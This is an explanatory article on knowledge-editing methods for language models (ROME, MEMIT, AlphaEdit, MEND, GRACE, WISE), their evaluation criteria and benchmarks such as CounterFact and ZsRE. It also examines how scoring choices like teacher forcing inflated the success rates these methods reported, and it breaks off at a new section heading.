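# Should language models be edited at all? How knowledge editing is tested and what it risks

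## What knowledge editing is and how its success is usually measured

Knowledge editing, also called model editing, means changing a trained language model's answer about a specific fact without retraining the whole model. Most methods alter a small part of the model's weights.

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. It produces longer text by adding one token and running again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, and most current models have billions of them. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the model's knowledge of the world starts to go out of date when training ends. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model from 2019 that may still rank Theresa May above Boris Johnson as British prime minister. Training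 on newer text would fix this, but the usual argument for editing is that such training costs far too much when only a handful of facts need to change.

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example (Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, French), about a French film actress. The edit replaces "French" with "English", so that the model completes the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". The new fact is deliberately false because of how the test data is designed.

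*Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) defines the task for a general model f(x; θ), with input x and weights θ. An edit is a triple ⟨x, y, a⟩, where y is the model's current output and a is the desired one. The editor has to find new weights θ′ so that the model outputs a for x and its outputs for all other inputs stay the same. Checking every other input is impossible, so in practice researchers test a finite sample. Changing θ in this way is called a weight edit, while other methods leave θ unchanged and store the new fact outside the model.

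### How ROME changes one fact

The largest family of weight edits is called locate-then-edit. These methods find the layers that seem to carry a fact, then change the weights in those layers. A typical example is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, turns each token of the prompt into a vector, its hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. Layer l adds two vectors to the hidden state h. The first, a, is the output of an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The second, m, is the output of a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which processes each token separately.

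$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}, \qquad m^{l} = W k^{l}$$

Here W is the last weight matrix of the MLP and k is the vector that enters it. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k encodes a subject, and the value Wk encodes what the model associates with that subject.

Their search method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times to find which hidden states matter most to the model's answer. The clean run records every hidden state. The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which usually makes the model get the answer wrong. The last run keeps the noise but restores one clean hidden state, and the resulting rise in the right answer's probability measures how much that state matters. Over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (a model with 1.5 billion parameters) could recall, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0%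 in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. Restoring the hidden state in layer 15 at the subject's last token raised the average by 8.7 percentage points. Restoring MLP outputs from several consecutive layers at that token raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

That result identifies a decisive token, "Darrieux" in the example, and a band of middle layers. But it is an average, and individual facts can differ. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive word was "Mitsubishi". ROME does not repeat the search for each fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) explains that ROME edits a layer fixed in advance from the averaged traces, which is layer 18 in GPT-2 XL.

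**Computing the key and the value.** To get the key k\*, ROME feeds the model short texts that end in "Danielle Darrieux", each with different random words in front, reads off k at the last token and takes the mean. The value v\* takes more work. ROME searches by gradient descent (many small corrections, each lowering an error) for a vector z which, when it replaces the MLP's output at "Darrieux", leads the model to answer "English". The error is

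$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\left[o^{*} \mid x_j + p\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'] \,\|\, P[\,\cdot \mid p']\right)$$

where o\* is the new object, p the prompt and x_j a random prefix. The first term falls as "English" becomes more probable. The second compares how the altered and the original model continue the phrase p′, "Danielle Darrieux is a", and grows if the two drift apart. It is there to stop the edit from turning the actress into something else. Up to this point no weight has changed.

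**Solving for the weights.** Let K and V hold the keys and values already in the layer. ROME looks for the matrix that disturbs them least while storing the new pair exactly:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K - V\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k^{*} = v^{*}$$

The quantity to minimise is the preservation term, and the constraint is the new fact. The problem has a solution in closed form:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^{*})^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v^{*} - Wk^{*}}{(C^{-1}k^{*})^{T}k^{*}}, \qquad C = KK^{T}$$

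There is no list of everything a model has stored, so ROME estimates C from 100,000 key vectors collected while the model processes Wikipedia. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* cancels the fraction and gives exactly v\*. Multiplying it by another subject's key k changes the output by Λ times (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small if k has little in common with Darrieux's key. The edit therefore affects other subjects more when their keys are similar to hers. The correction is the product of one column and one row, so it is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name. An edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on a single workstation GPU. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same method to Mamba, a non-transformer architecture.

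### Thousands of facts: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

Meng and colleagues meant ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, one at a time. The follow-up, MEMIT, is the work of Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, and it writes many facts in one go. An exact constraint for a single pair no longer fits, so MEMIT puts old and new associations into one least-squares objective:

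$$W_1 = \arg\min_{\hat W}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\hat W k_i - m_i\|^{2} + \sum_{i=n+1}^{n+u}\|\hat W k_i - m_i\|^{2}\right)$$

The first sum runs over the n associations to preserve and the second over the u new ones. With K₁ and M₁ for the new keys and values, and R = M₁ − W₀K₁ for the error that the old weights W₀ make on them, the change in weights is

$$\Delta = R K_1^{T}\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T}\right)^{-1}$$

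C₀ is again estimated from Wikipedia text, then multiplied by a factor λ of about 15,000 that sets the weight of the old associations. Raising λ preserves more of the original behaviour, but fewer edits succeed. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) calls this the preservation-memorisation objective and treats ROME and MEMIT as two versions of it, where ROME uses an equality constraint and MEMIT uses a squared error. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) describes EMMET, an algorithm that also uses the equality constraint but can edit many facts at once.

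MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, these are layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first computes a target hidden state for layer 8, then edits the layers from the lowest up. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the difference between the current and target states, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the hidden states after each step because changing one layer alters the input to all the layers above it.

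In MEMIT's objective the two sums pull against each other. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to remove the conflict by restricting the direction of the change. They collect keys K₀ for 100,000 Wikipedia triples and work out in which directions those keys have almost no extent. A projection matrix P then confines the weight change to these directions. If PK₀ = 0, it follows that

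$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

and the stored facts come out as before, however large Δ is. The preservation sum can then go, and the objective becomes

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^{2} + \|\Delta P\|^{2} + \|\Delta P K_p\|^{2}$$

V₁ holds the new values. The middle term keeps the change small, and the last term preserves the facts written by earlier edits, whose keys are in K_p. The code differs from MEMIT's by one line. The guarantee is a little weaker than it appears from the algebra. Real data seldom have directions of exactly zero extent, so Fang and colleagues accept every direction whose eigenvalue (a measure of that extent) is below 0.01. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, also point out that P comes from one fixed sample of facts, so the proof covers only that sample.

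### Other ways to edit

Learned editors train a second network to produce the weight change. Examples are De Cao and colleagues' KnowledgeEditor and Mitchell and colleagues' MEND. MEND starts from the gradient, the correction that ordinary training would make to teach the new answer. For a matrix with d rows and d columns, the gradient has d² entries, and d can reach about 10,000, so the full gradient is far too large an input for a small network. But the gradient for a single token is the product of two vectors of length d: the layer's input and the error signal at its output. MEND's network takes these two vectors and returns altered versions, whose product, suitably scaled, becomes the edit. Training rewards the edited model for giving the new answer to a reworded prompt and penalises any shift in its predictions on an unrelated one. Training such an editor takes hours or days, but each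 edit then takes roughly a tenth of a second.

A different family of methods leaves the original weights unchanged and adds modules or memories. *Transformer-Patcher* (2023) adds one neuron per mistake. WISE trains a copy of part of one layer to hold the edits, and sends a prompt through the copy when the prompt seems to concern one of them. GRACE keeps a table of hidden states, and when a new hidden state falls close enough to a stored one, it swaps in a replacement. The memory can also be plain text. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) includes one editor that places the new facts in front of the prompt and another that first retrieves the four most relevant ones. Researchers differ on whether this counts as editing. Liu and colleagues exclude it, while *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and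 colleagues, 2026) lists external memory as one of four types of editing.

The simplest approach is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on the new fact, with some constraint to limit the damage. An early version by Zhu and colleagues (2020) prevents any single weight from changing by more than a small amount ε. De Cao and colleagues objected that tiny weight changes can still alter many outputs. FT-M trains one MLP layer and counts errors only on the tokens of the new answer, not the prompt. LoRA freezes the model and trains two thin matrices, whose product it adds to a weight matrix. According to the survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), methods that adjust all the weights carry the new fact over well to related knowledge but easily damage unrelated knowledge.

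### The four criteria

Four measures have become standard, and Ren and colleagues give formulas for all of them. In these formulas, f⁰ is the original model, fᵗ is the model after t edits, and E_t is the set of those edits, each of which pairs a prompt x with its new answer y. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so each measure is the share of prompts that meet its condition.

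$$\text{Edit success} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim E_t}\ \mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_{y'} f^{t}(y'\mid x) = y\}$$

$$\text{Generalisation} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim N(E_t)}\ \mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_{y'} f^{t}(y'\mid x) = y\}$$

$$\text{Locality} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim O(E_t)}\ \mathbb{1}\{f^{t}(y\mid x) = f^{0}(y\mid x)\}$$

$$\text{Portability} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(E_t)}\ \mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_{y'} f^{t}(y'\mid x) = y\}$$

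Edit success, which many papers call reliability or efficacy, tests whether the model now completes the prompt used for the edit, "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", with "English". Generalisation tests rewordings N of that prompt, such as a question about the language Darrieux grew up speaking. Locality, also called specificity, tests whether answers to unrelated prompts O stay the same. For example, the model should still give French as Montesquieu's mother tongue. Portability tests what follows from the new fact. After the edit, the model should classify Darrieux's mother tongue as a Germanic language, not a Romance one. The portability set D also contains prompts that use other names for the subject and questions that reverse the relation.

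The measures need to be interpreted together. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on single facts without constraints, edit success reached 100% and generalisation 96.6%, but the model got nearly 90% of the prompts about similar subjects wrong.

The list grew over a few years. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, asked for reliability, locality and efficiency, meaning that edits should take little time and memory. They worked on image classifiers and machine translation rather than factual knowledge. In one test they gave 1,000 pictures random new labels, one edit each; the better variants of gradient descent succeeded every time and changed the classifier's overall error rate by less than two percentage points on average. Their criteria did not include rewording, though they noted that a lookup table of corrections would fail on a paraphrase.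 De Cao and colleagues applied the idea to factual knowledge and added a separate test for paraphrases, "equivalence accuracy", alongside success rate and "retain accuracy". They wanted the model's other outputs to stay the same even where they were wrong, since users of a working system may have analysed and tested them. Mitchell and colleagues used reliability, generality and locality, combined the first two into one number, and measured locality by how far the model's whole probability distribution moved. The 2022 papers on ROME and MEMIT kept the same three ideas under new names (efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores) and added checks on whether generated text is repetitive and whether its vocabulary fits the new fact. Portability came later, and Ren and colleagues find that many studies still leave it out.

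### ZsRE and CounterFact

Two datasets supply most of the prompts. ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) began in 2017 as a question-answering set, and De Cao and colleagues used it because it included paraphrases written by people. For the new answers, they chose the model's own next most likely answers, so these already had a fairly high probability. Mitchell and colleagues later added a randomly drawn question to each record as a test of locality. The version in the ROME paper has 10,000 records, each with one fact, one paraphrase and one unrelated fact. Pohl and colleagues explain that answers are scored token by token. If the target answer has four tokens and the model gives the highest probability to three of them, the record scores 0.75.

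Meng and colleagues found two weaknesses in ZsRE as a test. The model often already considered the new answers likely, and a random unrelated question seldom reveals damage, which is most likely among close neighbours of the edited subject. They therefore built CounterFact, whose 21,919 records each replace a true object with a false one. The Darrieux edit makes her a native speaker of English because the model is unlikely to have learned that from its training text, so a new answer must come from the edit.

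A record contains the edit prompt, two paraphrases, ten neighbourhood prompts and some openings for the model to continue in free text. One record changes the American football player Percy Snow from a linebacker into a goaltender. Its paraphrases put an irrelevant sentence before the question, such as a remark about the Indomalayan realm, and its neighbourhood prompts ask about other linebackers. The neighbours always share the subject's old object, because their keys then lie close to the edited one and a careless edit will change the model's answers about them too.

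CounterFact also has its own scoring rule. It compares two probabilities, that of the new object o\* and that of the true one oᶜ:

$$\text{Efficacy} = \mathbb{E}_i\ \mathbb{1}\{P[o_i^{*}\mid p_i] > P[o_i^{c}\mid p_i]\}$$

The paraphrase score applies the same comparison to the rewordings. The neighbourhood score reverses it, since "French" should still be more probable than "English" for Montesquieu. Locality is therefore judged here by whether the answer is correct, rather than by whether it is unchanged, as in the general formula.

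### Single, batch and sequential editing

The same method can face quite different tests. In single editing the experimenter changes one fact, takes the measurements and starts again from the original model. In batch editing the method receives many facts and computes one joint change. Sequential editing applies edits one after another to the same model, so that their effects accumulate. *Transformer-Patcher* defines this last setting for a stream of inputs x₁, x₂ and so on with correct answers y₁, y₂ and so on:

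$$f_t = \begin{cases} f_{t-1} & \text{if } f_{t-1}(x_t) = y_t \\ \mathrm{ME}(f_{t-1}, x_t, y_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

ME is the editing method, which is applied only where the current model is wrong. Tests often combine batch and sequential editing. In their main test of AlphaEdit, for example, Fang and colleagues make 2,000 edits in successive batches of 100. A score is hard to interpret without knowing how the edits were made. ROME's efficacy on GPT-J was 99.9% for single edits but 50.2% after 10,000 edits in sequence.

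### The first scores

Early methods scored very well under these rules. KnowledgeEditor changed 94.7% of the targeted answers on ZsRE with one update each, and over 99% when it could try repeatedly, while about 98% of other answers stayed the same. The table gives percentages for the three main locate-then-edit methods, with the unedited model's score in brackets.

| Editor | Model and setting | Dataset | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
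| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | GPT-2 XL, single edits | CounterFact | 100.0 (22.2) | 96.4 (24.7) | 75.4 (78.1) |
| ROME | GPT-J, single edits | CounterFact | 99.9 (16.3) | 99.1 (18.6) | 78.9 (83.0) |
| MEMIT | GPT-J, one batch of 10,000 | CounterFact | 98.9 (15.2) | 88.6 (17.7) | 73.7 (83.5) |
| MEMIT | GPT-J, one batch of 10,000 | ZsRE | 96.7 (26.4) | 89.7 (25.8) | 26.6 (27.0) |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B, 2,000 in sequence | CounterFact | 98.9 (7.9) | 94.2 (10.6) | 67.9 (89.5) |
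| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B, 2,000 in sequence | ZsRE | 94.5 (37.0) | 91.1 (36.3) | 32.6 (31.9) |

The locality figures for ZsRE give the model's accuracy on an unrelated question. The unedited model did no better, so the low figures don't show that editing reduced its accuracy.

Editing has also been demonstrated with true facts. Within a week of the American elections of November 2022, Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to write the winners of congressional and governors' races into GPT-J, with 100% efficacy and 94% generalisation. They also edited in the constellations of 289 stars, which raised accuracy from 53% to 86%. In a small comparison of ROME with constrained fine-tuning, 15 volunteers more often judged ROME's text consistent with the new fact, though somewhat less fluent.

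Researchers who rerun the code get similar main scores. Suresh and Hariharan repeated the AlphaEdit experiment on Llama 3 and measured an efficacy of 99.25% on CounterFact, compared with 98.90% in the original. Later critics accept that the tests produce such scores but argue that the scoring rules inflated them.

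## How scoring rules can overstate success

Suppose someone edits a model so that it gives English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue. Checking the edit by asking the model involves four choices: how to word the prompt, how the model produces its answer, where the answer ends, and what counts as correct. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that editing research had made all four choices in ways that raise the scores, and they measured how much each one contributes.

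### From 96.8% to 38.5%

QAEdit, the test set built for the paper, has 19,249 records drawn from three existing sets of questions: Natural Questions (queries that people typed into Google), TriviaQA (trivia questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions from OpenAI). In one record, the question is who Grete Stern was married to, and the target answer is Horacio Coppola. GPT-4 identified the subject of each question, which locate-then-edit methods need, and wrote a paraphrase to test generalisation. A randomly chosen ZsRE question tests locality.

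QAEdit differs from CounterFact in that its new answers are true. For each model, Yang and colleagues used only the questions it had got wrong, between 10,213 and 12,715 per model. The starting score is therefore zero, and the editor has to correct mistakes, which is what people would want it to do.

The study tested six methods (FT-M, MEND, a corrected version of ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and WISE) on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. MEND does not run on Llama 3. Each test used a single edit, so damage could not build up across edits.

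Every edit received two scores. The conventional score, used in earlier papers, takes the bare question as the prompt and compares the output with the target token by token. The other uses Yang and colleagues' WILD protocol (Without Intervention, Live Decoding), which puts a short instruction before the question and lets the model write until it produces a full stop, a line break or an end-of-text marker. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then judges the reply right or wrong. The table gives edit success in per cent for Llama-2-7b-chat on QAEdit.

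| Method | Conventional scoring | WILD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FT-M | 100.0 | 61.1 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 |
| Mean | 96.8 | 38.5 |

Both means come from the same model and the same questions, so the difference between them comes entirely from the scoring. Harder questions explain little of the drop. Averaged over all methods and models, edit success fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE, from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact and from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit. Scores for reworded questions also fell, for example from 77.9% to 35.1% on QAEdit.

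The ranking also changed, so anyone who chose an editor by its published scores could easily have chosen the wrong one. Conventional scoring puts all six methods within about seven points of each other, with WISE slightly ahead of ROME. Under WILD, ROME corrects nearly three times as many answers as WISE.

### What each choice contributes

Yang and colleagues ran controlled comparisons with Llama 3 8B on 3,000 QAEdit questions to separate the effects of the four choices. The table below orders their figures from the conventional score to the realistic one. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it, and the last column gives the unweighted average across the five methods.

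| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 97.1 |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 | 80.5 |
| Free generation, cut at the target's length | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 | 61.3 |
| Judge model instead of partial credit | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 | 54.5 |
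| Output runs until the model stops | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 34.4 |

Conventional tests prompt the edited model with exactly the words used for the edit. Yang and colleagues added "Please answer the question" before the question and labelled the question and answer "Q" and "A". Scores fell by five to seven points for four of the methods and by 59 for GRACE, probably because GRACE recognises an edited question by its hidden state, which the extra words shift. Such instructions usually improve the unedited Llama 3's answers. The test used only one short, friendly instruction, and Yang and colleagues expect richer or hostile text around the question to do more harm.

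**Teacher forcing.** A model that answers a real question builds each token on the tokens it has already written. Under teacher forcing, the tester feeds in the correct earlier tokens instead, whatever the model would have written. For a prompt x and a target answer y\*, the two procedures predict the j-th token as follows:

$$\text{free generation:}\quad \hat y_j = \arg\max_v\ p(v \mid x, \hat y_{<j}) \qquad\quad \text{teacher forcing:}\quad \hat y_j = \arg\max_v\ p(v \mid x, y^{*}_{<j})$$

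Teacher forcing is a normal part of training, and *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that it takes little compute because one pass through the model yields predictions for all the answer tokens. But users can't supply the correct beginning of an answer they are asking for. Yang and colleagues illustrate the effect with the question of who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The target is "BC Jean and Toby Gad", but the edited model starts with "Beyoncé". Without intervention, it writes "Beyoncé is the writer", which is wrong. With teacher forcing, the tester replaces "Beyoncé" with "BC", and the model then predicts "Jean". After the tester corrects a second error, the model also predicts "Toby" and "Gad". Three of the five tokens match, so the edit scores 0.6.

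A little arithmetic shows how large the effect can be. Take an answer of five tokens, and suppose that the model gets each one right 90% of the time when it is given a correct start. Teacher forcing then reports 90%. If errors at the five positions are independent, the model writes the whole answer correctly in only

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

or 59% of cases. The true figure depends on how the errors cluster. If they all fall on the same few edits, 90% of the answers come out right. If no answer ever contains two errors, only 50% do.

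When the prompt was the bare question, switching to free generation did not lower the score for FT-M, and lowered it by 1.8 points for ROME and 14.3 for WISE. With the instruction before the question, the losses were larger, ranging from 7.9 points for ROME to 37.6 for GRACE. A less secure edit goes wrong earlier in the answer, so teacher forcing masks more of the error.

Conventional scoring gives credit for each correct token, so an answer with the wrong surname can still earn most of the marks. When Yang and colleagues used the judge model instead, scores fell by an average of 2.5 points for bare questions and 6.8 points for questions with the instruction. With the instruction, scores under exact match, which accepts only the target string, were at most 3.3 points lower than under the judge.

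The effects of partial credit and teacher forcing are hard to separate. The models in this study always wrote their most probable token, so a freely written answer reproduces the target tokens if and only if every token is correct under teacher forcing. Teacher forcing with an all-or-nothing count would therefore give the same result as free generation with exact match, up to the target's length. The forced tokens raise the score because the tester gives credit for each one separately.

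If the correct answer has five tokens, a conventional test scores only five tokens of output, regardless of what the model would have written next. When Yang and colleagues let the output continue after a bare question, FT-M's score fell from 100% to 20.2%, ROME's from 95.4% to 47.8% and WISE's from 70.0% to 4.6%. The average loss across the five methods was 61 points. It was 20 points when the prompt included an instruction, which helps models finish their answers.

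The study's abstract names teacher forcing as the most severe problem, but in its figures, cutting the output at the target's length matters at least as much when the two are counted separately. For bare questions, the cut accounts for 61 points and teacher forcing for 4. With the instruction, they account for 20 and 19. The abstract is consistent with these figures if teacher forcing includes the cut, since a model that receives the target token by token cannot write past its end. The sizes are approximate, since ROME and MEMIT scored 12 to 14 points lower in this sample than on the full set of questions for the same model, where they reached 69.1% and 64.9%.

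### A thousand edits in a row

Corrections to a system in use arrive over time, so Yang and colleagues also applied 1,000 edits one after another, using questions that all three models had got wrong. Average edit success under WILD was about 9%, mostly because of FT-M, which averaged 40.5%. The other methods together averaged less than 3%, and ROME and MEMIT scored at or near zero on every model.

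FT-M achieved its result but changed most unrelated answers, keeping 7.2% of them intact on Llama 2, 20.4% on Mistral and 0.4% on Llama 3. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer but gave the new answer only about 2% of the time.

Scoring explains less of the failure here than it does for single edits. Even under the conventional rules, ROME never scored above 11.4% or MEMIT above 5.8%, because the edits had damaged the models. Grouping the edits into batches did not solve the problem. On Llama 3, MEMIT did best when it wrote all 1,000 facts in one batch, and FT-M did best with one fact at a time, but neither reached 30%. In a smaller test, MEMIT wrote 100 facts in five batches of 20. The first batch scored well at first, but its score fell with each later batch, and the later batches scored lower even when they had just been written.

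### Comparing two probabilities

CounterFact's own rule doesn't count matching tokens under teacher forcing, but it compares only the probabilities of the new answer and the old one. Suppose an edit is meant to change Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, and the edited model gives "English" a probability of 0.02, "French" 0.01 and "Italian" 0.40. The rule counts the edit as a success because "English" is more probable than "French", even though the model will most likely answer "Italian".

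Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *HiEdit* how much a scoring rule can overstate success. They made 8,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B with facts from CounterFact and scored them first by the usual comparison, then by whether the target tokens were the model's most probable ones. The table gives edit success as a percentage. RLEdit and HiEdit are editors trained by reinforcement learning, and HiEdit chooses which layers to change for each fact.

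| Editor | New answer beats old answer | Target tokens are the most probable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.2 | 0.3 |
| ROME | 59.3 | 1.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 73.1 | 11.6 |
| RLEdit | 66.4 | 27.9 |
| HiEdit | 66.5 | 31.7 |

Fine-tuning looks moderately successful in the first column but does worse than no editing in the second. AlphaEdit drops from first place to third. After thousands of edits, a model may give both answers tiny probabilities, so comparing them reveals little about what the model will write. Wang and colleagues add that the standard code trims the longer answer to the length of the shorter one, so part of a long name may go unchecked.

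Pohl and colleagues had already found that the choice of scoring rule can determine which editor ranks first. They took 2,048 examples from each of four datasets, edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL in batches of 16, and scored the same edited models in up to three ways: by ZsRE's token-by-token rule, by CounterFact's comparison, and by generating 20 tokens and searching them for the target string. On CounterFact with GPT-J, MEMIT came first of four editors under the comparison rule, with 86.6%. It came last under the token rule, with 31.2%, and third under string search, with 46.2%. The order was the same on GPT-2 XL. CounterFact and its scoring rule come from the research group that developed MEMIT. The rule favours MEMIT, though there is no sign that anyone chose it for that reason.

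The unedited model's ranking also changed with the scoring rule. On RippleEdits, a dataset about the consequences of an edit, it scored lowest under the token rule but beat all four editors on both models under string search. This is partly because RippleEdits includes questions about facts that an edit should not change, which an unedited model answers correctly by design.

String search seems the most natural of these rules because it checks text the model actually wrote, but it also makes mistakes. In one case, the prompt was about where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, and the target was "Rome". The model wrote about the Italian Parliament and the European Parliament, then added that De Gasperi was born in Rome, and the search counted this as a success. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 outputs by hand and found few correct answers that the search had missed. False successes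 became more common once the output went beyond about 30 tokens.

### Which rules are still in use

Teacher forcing spread largely through shared code. Yang and colleagues traced it from the evaluation scripts of ROME and of IKE, an early method that edits through the prompt, to later papers that reused them. EasyEdit, a widely used software package for editing experiments, also used teacher forcing until their study and now offers both protocols.

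The older scoring was still common in 2026. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) score edits under teacher forcing as the fraction of matching tokens. They find that editing a single well-chosen layer mostly gives a success rate above 0.95, which they describe as typically sufficient for practical deployment. The Mirage results make that hard to accept. In those tests, a corrected ROME scored 96.4% on ZsRE with Llama-2-7b-chat under the conventional rules, but 74.1% under WILD. The conventional score is close to the 96.7% that Datta and colleagues report for a similar method on Llama 2. Their comparison between layers may well hold, but the claim about deployment needs a different test. Wang and colleagues still lead with CounterFact's comparison and give the stricter scores in a second, smaller table.

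*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the same edits in three ways, using Llama 3 8B and facts from ZsRE. AlphaEdit's edit success was 96.2% under teacher forcing, 78.0% by exact match on freely written answers and 84.4% according to a judge model. On the same three measures, RLEdit scored 93.6%, 72.5% and 58.9%, and UltraEdit, another recent editor, scored 89.9%, 58.5% and 56.6%. Even without editing, the model scored 45.7% under teacher forcing, compared with 18.1% by exact match and 34.0% according to the judge.

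Other papers have moved to free generation. *CrispEdit* (2026) follows WILD for all but one of its tables, and *EtCon* (2025) asks the model to reason step by step and has a judge read the complete output. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core measure. The shift matters more for models that reason in writing before they answer, because teacher forcing on the answer skips the reasoning. *CRANE* (2026), which covers models that also take images, describes an edit that labels a picture of the UNAM Central Library as Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit succeeds under teacher forcing, but when the model can reason freely, its reasoning contradicts the edit. *CRANE* counts an edit as successful only if the answer matches and a judge confirms that the reasoning relies on the new fact.

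### Failing to learn and failing to stop

WILD also has weaknesses, including its use of a model as judge. Pohl and colleagues compared two judge models with human ratings. Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the human raters in 90% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset, which matched or slightly exceeded string search. The smaller Mistral-7B agreed in only 63% to 76%. Gu and colleagues object that judges are expensive and sensitive to the wording of their instructions. They also note that most targets have fewer than five tokens, while evaluation templates often allow outputs of up to 512. *CrispEdit* stops at 40, so two papers that nominally follow the same protocol can grade quite different texts.

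None of this overturns the Mirage result. The judge and exact match nearly agreed when the output ended at the target's length, so an erratic judge cannot explain the first three steps of the decline. The last step is more open to dispute because it depends on how the judge treats text after the answer. RLEdit's scores in the study by Gu and colleagues suggest the same problem. The judge is supposed to be more lenient than exact match, but its pass rate for RLEdit was 13.6 points lower, perhaps because it penalized answers for the text that followed.

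Yang and colleagues give three examples of such text. One edited model, asked who received the first Nobel Prize in physics, wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. A model asked for the first woman nominated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, gave the target name, Mary Kom, and continued with a remark about boxing and the Olympics. A model asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The first model gives the answer but fails to stop, while the last has a more serious problem, because it uses the target words in a sentence that makes the answer wrong.

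One would expect rambling from these methods, because FT-M and ROME both optimise for the tokens of the new answer and neither objective trains the model to stop there. If that is the cause, the fix could be as simple as adding an end marker to the target. The choice of model may also contribute. The controlled comparisons used Llama 3 8B without chat training, and such models often run on after an answer even when unedited. However, Llama-2-7b-chat, which has had chat training, still averaged only 38.5%. A good control would be to measure how often each unedited model gives a correct answer and then spoils it with further text.

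The controlled comparisons roughly separate answers that were wrong from the start from those that went wrong later. With the instruction in place, 21.7% of ROME's answers were already wrong at the target's length, and a net 22.7% more became wrong as the text continued. The figures were 24.9% and 22.3% for FT-M, and 29.6% and 17.5% for MEMIT. The later errors are net figures because some replies become correct only when the model has room for a full sentence. About half of the failures for ROME and FT-M therefore came after a correct start. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the decline in GRACE and WISE to errors after a correct answer. That fits GRACE only when the prompt is the bare question, because with the instruction in front, only 0.3% of its answers were right even at the target's length.

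Even when any text after the answer is ignored, average success in this test is 54.5%, compared with 97.1% under conventional scoring. Failure to stop after the answer therefore accounts for about a third of the overall gap. The rest comes from edits that fail when the prompt changes slightly or the model has to write the answer unaided.

A right-or-wrong verdict cannot separate these cases. Some newer tests use a scale instead. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), a judge grades each reply from 0 to 5 and gives the lower grade when in doubt. One of its examples gets a 3 because the model states the edited fact but drifts off the subject before it reaches the conclusion the question asked for. Another gets a 0 because the model states the edited fact, then takes it back and answers from its original knowledge.

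## Whether the model has learned the fact or only a shortcut

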